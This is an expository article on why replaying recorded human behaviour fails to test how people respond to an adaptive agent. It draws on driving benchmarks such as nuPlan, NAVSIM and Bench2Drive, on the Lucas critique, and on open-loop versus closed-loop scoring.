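# Why replayed human behavior cannot test how humans react to an adaptive agent

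## What a replay contains and what it leaves out

Replay testing evaluates a system that deals with people by running it against a recording of people. Engineers use it on driving programs, robots that share space with pedestrians, news recommenders and language models. It costs little, endangers nobody, and gives two versions of a system exactly the same test, which a road trial cannot do. Its weakness is that the people in the recording were responding to an earlier system or another person, and their responses stay the same whatever the new system does.

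The *agent* is the system under test, which may be a driving program, a robot, a recommender or a language model. When the agent drives a car, the other people on the road are *road users*. A *log* records what people did and what an earlier system or other people did around them. In a *replay*, people do exactly what they did in the log, whatever the agent now does.

An *open-loop test* scores the agent's output against the log, and the output has no effect on what happens next. For example, a driving program sees a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next few seconds, which is scored on how closely it matches the human driver's. The recording then continues along the human's route, whatever path the program proposed. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent's actions affect what happens next. If the program steers left, the simulated car goes left, and the next scene shows the road from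 its new position.

Closed-loop testing does not by itself make the other people in the scene react. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities and offers replayed road users in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. *DriveMLP* (2026) even trains its driving program this way, letting it steer freely while every other vehicle keeps to its recorded track.

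A *reactive simulation* is a closed-loop test in which simulated people respond to the agent. Their responses can be quite limited. In nuPlan's reactive mode, cars follow the center of their lane and choose their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that slows a car as it closes on the one ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log because the benchmark's makers judged them too hard to model. The rule-based drivers in *Waymax* (2023), a simulator for driving research, keep to their recorded path and adjust only their speed, so they can brake for the agent but can't swerve around it. In a *live test*, real people interact with the agent.

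*MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the words differently. It criticizes the self-driving industry for relying largely on "open-loop replay", meaning that the traffic does not react and the car cannot carry out its own actions.

### The argument

The case against using replay to test how people react is short enough to write as a list:

1. A log holds people's responses to the actions that someone took during the recording.
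2. The agent under test acts differently, at least some of the time.
3. What people do depends on what the agent does.
4. Therefore, wherever the agent acts differently, the log lacks the responses that the test needs.

The log supplies P(response | logged action), the probability of each response given what the earlier driver or system did. Replay assumes this equals P(response | new action), the probability needed for the test.

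A log does not even supply the whole of P(response | logged action). Drivers in identical situations do different things, and a recorder catches only one of them. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *Sim Agents*, its contest in simulating road users, therefore asks entrants for 32 different continuations of every recorded scene, though it has only one real continuation to compare them with. The contest rules also make plain how responses depend on the past. Entrants must model everyone else's next position as

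P(others now | others' past positions, tested car's past positions, map and other scene information).

In a replay, the "tested car" in that expression is still the recorded one. If the agent departs from the log at second two, the recorded responses at seconds three, four and five are still responses to what the recorded car did. The same problem arises in conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates tests on fixed transcripts from tests in which the user's next message depends on the model's reply.

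A larger log might get around the problem. In a thousand hours of traffic, somebody probably did take the new action, and a model could learn from those moments. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) builds such a model to answer questions like "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

People in a log act for reasons. Most drivers who brake do so for a red light or a queue, and the driver behind can often see the light too. The log then shows followers braking promptly, partly because they saw the light. When an agent brakes for a shadow on an open road, the follower has no such cue. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a model that conditions its predictions on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action that nobody chose. Statisticians write P(response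 | do(action)) for the probability of a response when someone sets the action from outside, which can differ from the ordinary conditional probability, P(response | action), that a log yields. A bigger log therefore helps only when combined with some assumption about why people acted as they did.

### A car that brakes

Two cars travel in line at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 12 m between them. In the log, both drivers held their speed. In the replay, the agent drives the front car and slows at 2 m/s² for 2 s, to 11 m/s. The table compares the replayed follower with a driver who brakes the same way one second later.

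| Time since braking began | Speed of front car | Gap to replayed follower | Gap to driver who brakes 1 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 12 m | 12 m |
| 1 s | 13 m/s | 11 m | 11 m |
| 2 s | 11 m/s | 8 m | 9 m |
| 3 s | 11 m/s | 4 m | 8 m |
| 4 s | 11 m/s | 0 m | 8 m |

The replayed follower stays at 15 m/s. It gets 4 m closer while the front car is braking, closes the remaining 8 m at 4 m/s, and hits the front car after 4 s. The late driver also gets 4 m closer, but then both cars are travelling at 11 m/s and the gap stays at 8 m. When a driver copies the front car's braking, the gap shrinks by the change of speed times the delay, here 4 m/s times 1 s, so this driver could be almost 3 s late without hitting the front car. The two gaps are the same for the first second because the driver has not yet responded to anything, so a replay stays accurate for that long after the agent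 departs from the log.

The collision is a *false alarm*, a test failure that a real person would have prevented. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes the same case, in which slight braking causes an unrealistic crash with the car behind. The paper calls the general problem simulation drift.

Most of the contacts counted in a replay test can be false alarms, meaning that a road user able to react would have avoided them. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two driving programs, LatentDriver and PlanT, to avoid hazards that emerge from behind other vehicles and similar cover. The training made both programs slow down and stop more often. The researchers then ran them through 148 recorded encounters, in 109 of which the other road user was following from behind. Under replay, LatentDriver came into contact with the other road user in 23.4% of encounters and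 PlanT in 34.2%. When the researchers let the followers brake at up to 3.4 m/s², with a one-second delay in what they saw of the car, the contact rates fell to 6.1% and 11.3%.

Versions of the two programs trained only on ordinary recordings made contact in 3.4% and 2.5% of encounters under replay. Judged by replay alone, hazard training therefore appears to raise LatentDriver's contact rate by 20 percentage points, but the rise is less than 3 points when the followers can brake.

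Some of the contacts that remain look like real faults. One of PlanT's three training runs had 13 rear contacts, and shortly before 10 of them the car had braked harder than 3.4 m/s², the followers' limit. These contacts still need careful interpretation because a formula controls the followers. Their limit is a figure that highway engineers use to calculate stopping distances, and a frightened driver can brake harder than that.

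nuPlan tries to repair the problem by penalizing only the collisions for which the agent is at fault, and Ma and colleagues tried a version of its rule. It brings the hazard-trained programs down to 3.4% and 2.5%. But it does so by blaming the follower for such rear contacts, so it removes the real faults along with the false alarms. Suppose the agent in the worked example had cut in 3 m ahead of the other car and then braked. A driver one second late needs 4 m, so he would have hit it. A rule that blames whoever is behind would excuse the agent all the same.

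### A car that pushes in

The opposite error is a *false pass*: the agent gets through the test because a recorded person happened to make room for it.

An agent is about to pull out of a side road onto a main road, and needs 2.5 s to get clear of the junction. A car on the main road is 30 m from the junction, travelling at 15 m/s. In the log, its driver began to brake at 3 m/s² just then, perhaps to let somebody out or to look for a house number. He therefore reaches the junction after 2.8 s, and the agent gets clear with about 2 m to spare. A driver who held his speed would arrive after 2 s, with the agent still in the way. One who saw the agent pull out and took a second to respond would have to brake at about 6.7 m/s² to miss it, roughly double the braking rate highway engineers use. The agent passes every time the replay is run, because the recorded driver always brakes.

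Current methods could plausibly produce pushy agents of this kind. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) warns that planners which predict other drivers' moves from their own intended move may become too aggressive, because their predictions implicitly assume that everyone else will yield. Replaying a log of polite drivers would not expose this problem.

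Replay can also hide an agent's excessive dependence on others. Bergamini and colleagues built a planner that imitated human drivers, and found that it had wrongly learned to treat other cars' movement as a cue to move. Replayed cars set off when they did in the recording, whatever the planner does, so it still gets its cue. The fault became apparent once the other cars could respond to the planner.

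There is still a serious argument for replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, on the ground that a reactive test would mix up the agent's mistakes with the traffic model's. *DriveMLP* uses replay for a related reason. It rewards its program for staying near the recorded human drive, which would no longer be a sensible standard if the other cars had moved differently.

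Replay is itself a traffic model, one in which nobody responds, so the worry about traffic models applies to it too. Its errors also affect some agents more than others. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) scored several planners on 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, using eight kinds of traffic, one of them replay. A planner that had learned by trial and error among copies of itself scored 38.8 out of 100 under replay, its worst result, and between 44.3 and 59.5 under the other seven. SMART, a planner that imitates recorded drivers, scored 37.7 under replay, its best result, and between 21.5 and 36.2 under the others. This is likely because an imitator stays closer to the recorded drive, so the replayed traffic better fits what it does.

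In replay, the two score about one point apart. With each of the other seven kinds of traffic, the self-taught planner leads by at least 12 points. None of that traffic was human, so we cannot tell from the scores which comparison is right. But a developer who chooses replay to be neutral is still making a choice that favors some agents over others.

### Reaction and adaptation

So far, the people described have had settled habits. The late driver in the braking example always copies the car in front after one second, and he only needs to see that car to do so. This is a *reaction*, a person's response to the agent within one encounter. *Adaptation* is a change in a person's habits or expectations after repeated encounters.

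Suppose that every day on his way to work, the same driver ends up behind cars that brake for shadows. On the first morning he brakes a second late. After a month he may hang back 30 m or overtake at the first chance. By then, both his next move and the rule that produces his moves have changed.

Economists met this problem long before anyone replayed traffic. In the 1970s, governments compared policies with the help of large statistical models, which economists had fitted to past data on prices, spending and employment. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such comparisons were invalid however well the models had predicted the economy so far. He wrote the standard model in roughly this form:

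next state of the economy = F(present state, policy, θ, chance).

Here θ stands for the numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists usually estimated θ from past data, put a new policy into the formula and calculated the result. Lucas objected that people take the policy they expect into account when they decide how to behave. If λ describes the rule that the government follows, then θ depends on λ, written θ(λ), and a new policy changes both what people respond to and how they respond.

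His example of an investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their tax bill, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The best estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, assumed that firms took every tax change to be permanent. But governments wanted the credit as a temporary boost in bad years, and a firm that expects a credit to vanish has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas compared a credit that firms believe to be permanent with one that comes often and never lasts. The ratio of their effects on the capital that firms want to hold is

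(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ),

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ the yearly rate at which equipment wears out. With r at 14% and δ at 15%, the ratio is about 7. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas put it at about 4.5. These figures come from a simplified model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to lower them somewhat. Even so, the same credit offered to the same firms could have several times the effect, purely because of what they believed about the rule behind it.

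In agent testing, the critique applies not only to replay but also to reactive simulations that learn drivers' behavior from a log. Such a simulation lets people's moves vary, which a replay does not, but it fixes the rule that produces those moves, and that rule reflects habits people formed around the old agent. The simulation can therefore be right about the first morning with a new agent and wrong about the following month, as people's habits change.

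Lucas had in mind firms and consumers who work out their best course given what they know, and few drivers do that, so the parallel is imperfect. But the argument requires only that habits depend on experience or expectation.

Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasts. He also thought one could estimate people's responses to a stable, well-understood policy from past data, provided the data showed how θ had varied with λ. For an agent, that would mean logs from several earlier agents, each in use long enough for people to get used to it. People's behavior can also change quickly. Lucas pointed out that a tax surcharge announced as temporary would shift people's spending habits at once. Similarly, the first time a driver sees that the car ahead has nobody at the wheel, they may treat it differently from a car with a human driver.

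### When replay is sound

The argument against replay rests on premises that can each be false in a particular test, so a deviation from the recorded tracks does not always break the fidelity of the interaction. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) goes too far in holding that any deviation does.

If the agent repeats the logged action, P(response | new action) equals P(response | logged action), and the recording is the best possible evidence of how people respond. The agent has to match the log from the start of the encounter, because people respond to what it did a few seconds ago as well as to what it is doing now. Bergamini and colleagues measured how far simulated road users strayed from their real positions while the car followed its recorded path. The error for replay was zero, as it has to be. But when they placed a stationary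 car in front of a moving one, every replayed scene ended in a collision.

The agent may also barely affect people. A driver on the far side of a crash barrier will do much the same whether the agent brakes or not. Distance is a poor guide to influence because two road users can be close together without interacting, as *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* offers a better measure. A model predicts what driver B will do, first without driver A's future path as input and then with it. The influence of A on B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the measure to Waymo's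 recordings and found much larger values in the set of interactive scenes than in the standard set. A low value is a reason to trust a replay, but a limited one, because the model learned from a log and the measure can count a shared cause, like the red light, as influence.

Replay sometimes changes average scores very little, perhaps because the other cars seldom need to react to the planner. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored four planners on a scale from 0 to 1, once among replayed cars and once among reactive ones. Two scores rose and two fell, none by more than 0.05. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, a planner can do well on the most widely used set of nuPlan scenes by following its lane and checking for collisions, with hardly any need to negotiate with other drivers. Still, an average can stay the same even when replay produces errors, because false alarms and false passes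 can cancel out.

Finally, the log may contain randomized actions like the new ones. The earlier system's rule for choosing actions is called the *logging policy*. If that rule chose actions at random, the situation did not influence which action people saw, so the red-light problem disappears and P(response | action) in the log equals P(response | do(action)). A tester can then reweight the logged events by how much more likely the new agent is than the old one to take the logged action, which is called *importance weighting*. This works only if the old system had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. News sites can meet that condition because showing a few readers random headlines does little harm, but it would be dangerous for a car to brake at random in traffic.

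The method is harder to use for long encounters, even where randomizing is harmless. If the old system picked evenly among ten actions at each step, a given sequence of five actions would appear on average once in 100,000 tries. Random actions also show how people react much better than how they adapt. A reader who occasionally saw a random headline still formed her habits around the old site, so her clicks cannot show what she would do after six months with the new one.

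## Driving plans scored against a recorded drive

The cheapest way to test a driving program on recorded traffic is an open-loop test, in which the program proposes plans but never drives. Testers usually score the plans by *average displacement error*, also called L2 error, which is the average distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones:

error = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at step t − recorded position at step t‖,

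where T is the number of steps and the bars stand for straight-line distance. A plan that copies the human drive exactly has an error of zero.

There are usually several good ways to drive, but the log contains only one. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked van at 15 m/s with 0.4 m to spare, and the test compares positions every half second for 3 s. A plan that follows the same line at 14 m/s falls another 0.5 m behind at each step, so its average error is 1.75 m, even though it is safe. A plan that keeps the driver's speed but drifts half a meter toward the van hits it, yet has an error of at most 0.5 m.

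### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether models that make small steering errors on recorded drives also drive well. They used CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, cars and pedestrians, and recorded a program that knew the map and everyone's exact position. They trained 45 models to imitate the program's steering from camera images, varying the training data, the network and the training method. The program still controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers then measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and had it steer on 25 trips across town.

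Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. In a town new to the models, three of them had almost identical errors, between 0.0065 and 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips.

The researchers also examined two models with similar errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other finished most of them. The crashes usually came from turning at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake is brief, so it barely affects the average error over a long recording.

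The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added images from two cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. Those images resemble what the front camera would record if the car had strayed, so they test whether a model can steer back. This suggests that much of what the ordinary error did not measure was the ability to recover from a mistake.

### Planners without cameras

Research on planning later turned to real recordings, especially nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 scenes mainly from Boston and Singapore. Two leading planners on it, UniAD and VAD, use cameras all around the car to detect other road users and predict their movements before planning. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared such planners with a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent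 positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network's average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD. VAD's plans hit obstacles slightly less often, in 0.14% of samples compared with 0.19%, a difference of two or three samples in 4,819.

The collision counts were also unreliable. They came from laying the plan over a map of the other road users' recorded positions, divided into squares half a meter wide. About 2% of the human drivers' own paths overlapped an occupied square on that map, though no driver had hit anything.

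Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past positions too, because a human driver had produced them. They also had to recalculate every planner's error with the same code because, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out, the code released with VAD calculates the error differently from UniAD's. The choice of calculation can change the result a lot. The slower plan in the van example is 3 m off after 3 s but 1.75 m off on average, and either figure could be reported as its error.

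| Planner | Cameras | Average error | Plans that run into the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold current speed and direction | No | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Network given only the car's motion and a command | No | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |

In the last column, which was new, the camera-based planners are ahead again. But the cameras had little effect on the error scores. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but its error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 m.

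The blind network scores well partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, and partly because the recorded speed it receives was set by a human who was watching the road. When a driver notices a child near the curb and eases off the accelerator, the network's input shows the car slowing. The network can then predict braking because the driver has already begun to brake. If the network drove the car itself, no human would begin braking for it. Zhai and colleagues recognized this limitation and called their network an "impractical toy".

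Displacement error can expose a planner that ignores the road if the scenes are hard enough to require perception. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving than nuScenes, the network from Zhai and colleagues had the largest displacement error of the planners tested. It also drove worst when it controlled the car, succeeding on 1% of its runs. This result doesn't show that displacement error can rank planners that are all fairly good, but researchers still use it that way. For example, *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) compares UniAD and VAD in highway work zones by displacement error and collision rate.

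### Predicting the human and driving the car

The clearest evidence that prediction and driving are different skills comes from nuPlan. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners in both open loop and closed loop on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The open-loop score is based on how far an 8 s plan departs from the human drive. In closed loop, the planner drives for 15 s among replayed road users and is scored on progress, safe distances, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, with heavy penalties for causing collisions or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

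| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the lane's center line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, from the map and other road users | 82 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, from an overhead picture of the scene | 64 | 73 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Formula that follows the lane and keeps a gap | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of that formula and picks the best | 42 | 93 |

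The order is almost reversed. In one scene, the Intelligent Driver Model took a different lane from the human driver and drove along it without trouble, but lost most of its open-loop score for doing so. PDM-Open correctly predicted the human's lane, but when it steered the car, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

The researchers also built a hybrid planner, which shows that the open-loop score can have little to do with how well a car drives. The hybrid takes the first 2 s of its plan from PDM-Closed and uses a learned network to make the rest look more like a human drive. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 s before the next plan arrives, so the car drives just as it did under PDM-Closed. The closed-loop score stays at 93, while the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

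### Errors that compound

An open-loop test can mislead because it leaves out both how people react to the agent and how the agent's own errors compound. The second problem would arise even with no one else on the road. In the test, every plan starts from the human's path, whereas a car that drives itself must plan from wherever its earlier errors have left it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a planner trained to imitate people has few examples of driving from such positions, so one error makes the next more likely.

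Suppose a planner goes wrong at one step in 1,000 while on the human's path, and never recovers once off it. Over 150 steps, or 15 s at ten steps a second, an open-loop test will find 0.15 wrong steps on average. When the planner drives, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about t/1,000. Adding up these chances over 150 steps gives an average of about 11 wrong steps, some 70 times as many. For an error chance of ε at each step and T steps, the expected number of wrong steps rises from εT to about εT²/2. Real planners can often recover, so this is close to the worst case.

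The nuPlan results help separate the effects of compounding errors from those of human reactions. The other road users follow the log in both columns of the table, so their reactions cannot explain why the ranking changes. The change must come from compounding errors and from differences in what the two scores measure. When Dauner and colleagues replaced the replayed cars with rule-based ones, no planner's closed-loop score changed by more than 4 points.

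The human driver's recorded path, entered as if it were another planner, was more sensitive to the change in traffic, scoring 94 among replayed cars and 80 among rule-based ones. This is probably because the tested car was following a recording and could not brake when the other cars behaved differently than they had on the day of the drive.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM is an attempt to keep the convenience of an open-loop test without treating the human's path as the only right answer. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, describe a test that runs as follows:

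1. The agent receives camera images from a recorded scene, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction: left, straight or right. It may also use laser scans.
2. It commits to a plan for the next 4 s and gets no further information.
3. A simulated car follows the plan as well as its steering and acceleration allow, while the other road users replay the log.
4. The benchmark calculates a score between 0 and 1 for the scene, then averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes.

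The score is

collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × distance + 2 × comfort) / 12.

*Collision* is 0 if the agent causes a crash with a road user, 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. *Road* is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. *Progress* is how far the car gets as a fraction of how far PDM-Closed could safely get. *Distance* is 1 unless the car comes within 0.9 s of a collision at its current speed and heading, and *comfort* is 1 if the car accelerates and turns smoothly. A safe, smooth plan that makes 80% of the possible progress therefore scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92, whichever lane the human chose.

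NAVSIM also fixes two weaknesses of the nuScenes tests. Those tests took the turn command from where the human drove next, which reveals part of the human's route, so NAVSIM takes it from the planned route on the map instead. NAVSIM also leaves out scenes in which holding speed and direction scored above 0.8. On the remaining scenes, that strategy averages about 0.21, a network without cameras 0.66, and the planners with cameras 0.83 to 0.84.

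### What the fault rule removes and leaves

Like nuPlan, NAVSIM counts only collisions that its rules classify as the agent's fault. According to *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, the agent is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if the contact is on its side while it is in a junction or across more than one lane.

This removes the false alarm in the earlier braking example. It also excuses an agent that keeps to its lane on an open road when a replayed car hits it in the side.

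Under this rule, other false alarms still count as the agent's fault. An agent may enter a junction half a second earlier than the human did and collide side-on with a replayed car whose driver could have avoided the collision by slowing slightly. If a pedestrian in the log walked behind the human's car, a slower agent may hit the replayed pedestrian with its front bumper, although a real pedestrian would have waited.

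The rule also leaves several kinds of false pass:

- The agent brakes too hard or cuts in too close for anyone behind to stop, which the rule excuses just as nuPlan's does. The distance score ignores some road users behind the agent as well.
- The recorded driver happened to make room, as in the earlier side-road example, so there is no collision for the rule to judge.
- The plan leads to trouble after the 4 s are up, for instance by leaving the car stranded across a junction.

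A fault rule can only classify collisions that occur in the replay, so it cannot add those that a real person's behavior would have caused.

Dauner and colleagues checked NAVSIM's score against closed-loop driving in nuPlan, using 151 planners and 396 scenes. For all five types of planner, NAVSIM's score tracked the closed-loop results better than a displacement-based score did. The other road users in those closed-loop runs were also replayed, except in one comparison that used rule-based cars, where the agreement changed little. The check therefore shows mainly that a single 4 s plan is a fair guide to 15 s of driving, which is useful evidence about compounding errors but little evidence about human reactions. Dauner and colleagues recommend using NAVSIM alongside a simulator like CARLA.

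### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*Bench2Drive* makes that comparison possible because it runs in CARLA and its traffic can respond to the agent. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) created it because open-loop tests could not fully reflect how well a planner drives. It has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

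In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and found eight planners with full scores on both benchmarks. The NAVSIM figures here are percentages.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision score | NAVSIM progress score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
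| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The planners' overall scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive have a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the planners in the same order. NAVSIM's progress score has a correlation of 0.83 with Bench2Drive's driving score, while its collision score has a correlation of only 0.45. The two benchmarks rank three of the 28 pairs of planners in opposite order. SafeDrive scores higher than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM but lower than both on Bench2Drive, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place.

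Displacement error does much worse. For seven planners with both figures, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the correlation calculated from their printed numbers is −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1. Seven planners are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but UniAD has the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

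The sample of eight planners is also small. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The interval for progress is about 0.3 to 0.97, and for collisions about −0.4 to 0.9. These overlap too much to establish that progress is the better predictor. The collision scores also lie within 2 points of each other, so there is little variation to correlate.

All three reversals involve the five best planners on NAVSIM, and the rank correlation among those five is only 0.6. NAVSIM scores evidently separate weak planners from strong ones, but they are less useful for choosing between two strong ones. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run. The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data.

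Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalizes when a car drives too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because they used a version of the scoring that reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it.

A planner would not necessarily score better by making more progress, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a direct test on Bench2Drive, in which the researchers made one trained planner choose the highest speed it predicted to be safe instead of a mid-range one. Its driving score fell from 74.3 to 69.5, and its success rate fell from 49% to 40%.

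### Who drives the other cars

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive could disagree because errors compound on Bench2Drive, because its traffic responds to the planner, or because its images are computer graphics. Wang and colleagues suggest the first two causes. They describe a planner that is slightly too slow, misses a green light, falls behind schedule and eventually runs out of time. Such compounding needs a long drive, but according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), a Bench2Drive route is only about 150 m long, which takes 18 s at 30 km/h. To isolate the effect of reactions, a tester could run each planner twice over the same routes, once among cars that respond and once among cars that repeat their movements from an earlier run. The eight published scores do not include this comparison.

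Even if the other road users' reactions had a clear effect, those reactions would be programmed. Bench2Drive is built on the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard driving test in which software controls all the other road users. CARLA's *Traffic manager* page describes a program that moves cars along their lanes, obeys traffic lights and avoids collisions. A tester can set each car's probability of ignoring the lights, so that some drive worse than others. For staged events, such as a car cutting in, CARLA provides a second program, Scenario Runner, which carries out maneuvers written in advance.

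Software can drive very well among other software. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists a driving score of 97 for PDM-Lite, the program that supplied example drives for training several of the planners on Bench2Drive.

The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that a plan's score among recorded people is a reasonable guide to driving among programmed cars. It is evidence about human drivers only to the extent that the programs respond as people do, which neither benchmark measures. Both benchmarks could also score the same plan too high, which would not lower the correlation. For example, the agent that pushes in from a side road could pass on NAVSIM because the recorded driver braked, and on Bench2Drive because the program brakes to avoid a collision. Finding out whether real drivers would brake in time requires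 observing them when an agent pulls out in front of them.

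## Recorded traffic replayed around a car that drives itself

When a driving program controls the simulated car, its errors can build up as they would on the road. In many such tests, however, everyone else still follows the log. nuPlan's replay mode repeats these steps ten times a second for 15 s:

1. The agent receives the positions of the road users around it and plans a path.
2. The simulator moves the agent's car a tenth of a second along that path, as far as its steering and acceleration allow.
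3. The simulator moves everyone else to the positions that the log gives for that moment.

A replayed car's position depends only on the time elapsed, so the car behind the agent does not slow down when the agent does. An agent that drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded driver is 5 m behind the driver's recorded position after 5 s and 15 m behind it after 15 s. If the recorded gap to the car behind was 12 m, that car hits the agent after 12 s. In general, a replayed follower with a gap of *g* meters hits an agent that is *u* m/s slower than the recorded driver after *g*/*u* seconds. A slightly slow planner can therefore pass a 5 s test but fail a 15 s test.

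Drift can also make people's behavior unrealistic without causing any contact. Suppose an oncoming driver in the log waited for the recorded car to pass before turning left. If the agent stops to let her go, she keeps waiting for the recorded car, which is no longer there. She then turns at the recorded moment, even if the agent has started moving again.

### One planner, two kinds of traffic

Bergamini and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division measured how such drift affects a test. They ran the same planner among replayed road users and among simulated ones controlled by SimNet, a neural network.

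SimNet controls each road user separately. At every step it receives an overhead picture of the scene, centered on that road user, and outputs a steering angle and a speed. The simulator then moves everyone and draws new pictures for the next step. SimNet learned from about 1,000 hours of driving that 20 Lyft cars recorded. When the tested car kept to its recorded path, SimNet's road users were on average 3.0 m from their real positions after 5 s. When the researchers put a stationary car in front of a moving car controlled by SimNet, the moving car avoided it in 97% of scenes.

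The planner was based on ChauffeurNet, an earlier program that learned to drive by imitating people. These are the numbers of failures in each kind of traffic:

| Failure | Replayed traffic | SimNet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Failure to move | 32 | 124 |

The researchers then examined individual failures and found that some rear collisions under replay were false alarms, in which the planner drove slightly slower than the human had and the replayed car behind ran into it. In other scenes, the planner didn't move when the light turned green, and the car behind set off as it had in the log and hit it. A real driver would have waited, so these collisions were also unrealistic, but the planner should have moved. A rule like NAVSIM's, which excuses an agent hit from behind, would discard both kinds of collision,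 and the planner's failure to move would show up only as lost progress.

Both kinds of rear collision disappear in SimNet traffic because the following cars stop. A planner that sits at a green light then counts as failing to move, which explains only part of the rise in those failures from 32 to 124. Rear collisions fell by 58, so at least 34 of the 92 new failures had another cause. The researchers found that the planner would not set off at a junction while the cars around it were stationary.

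It could have learned this from ordinary traffic. When a light turns green, the waiting cars set off within a few seconds of each other, so a neighboring car's movement predicts the driver's movement nearly as well as the light does. A program trained only to predict what the human does next therefore gains little accuracy by relying on the light instead of the neighboring car. Researchers call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*.

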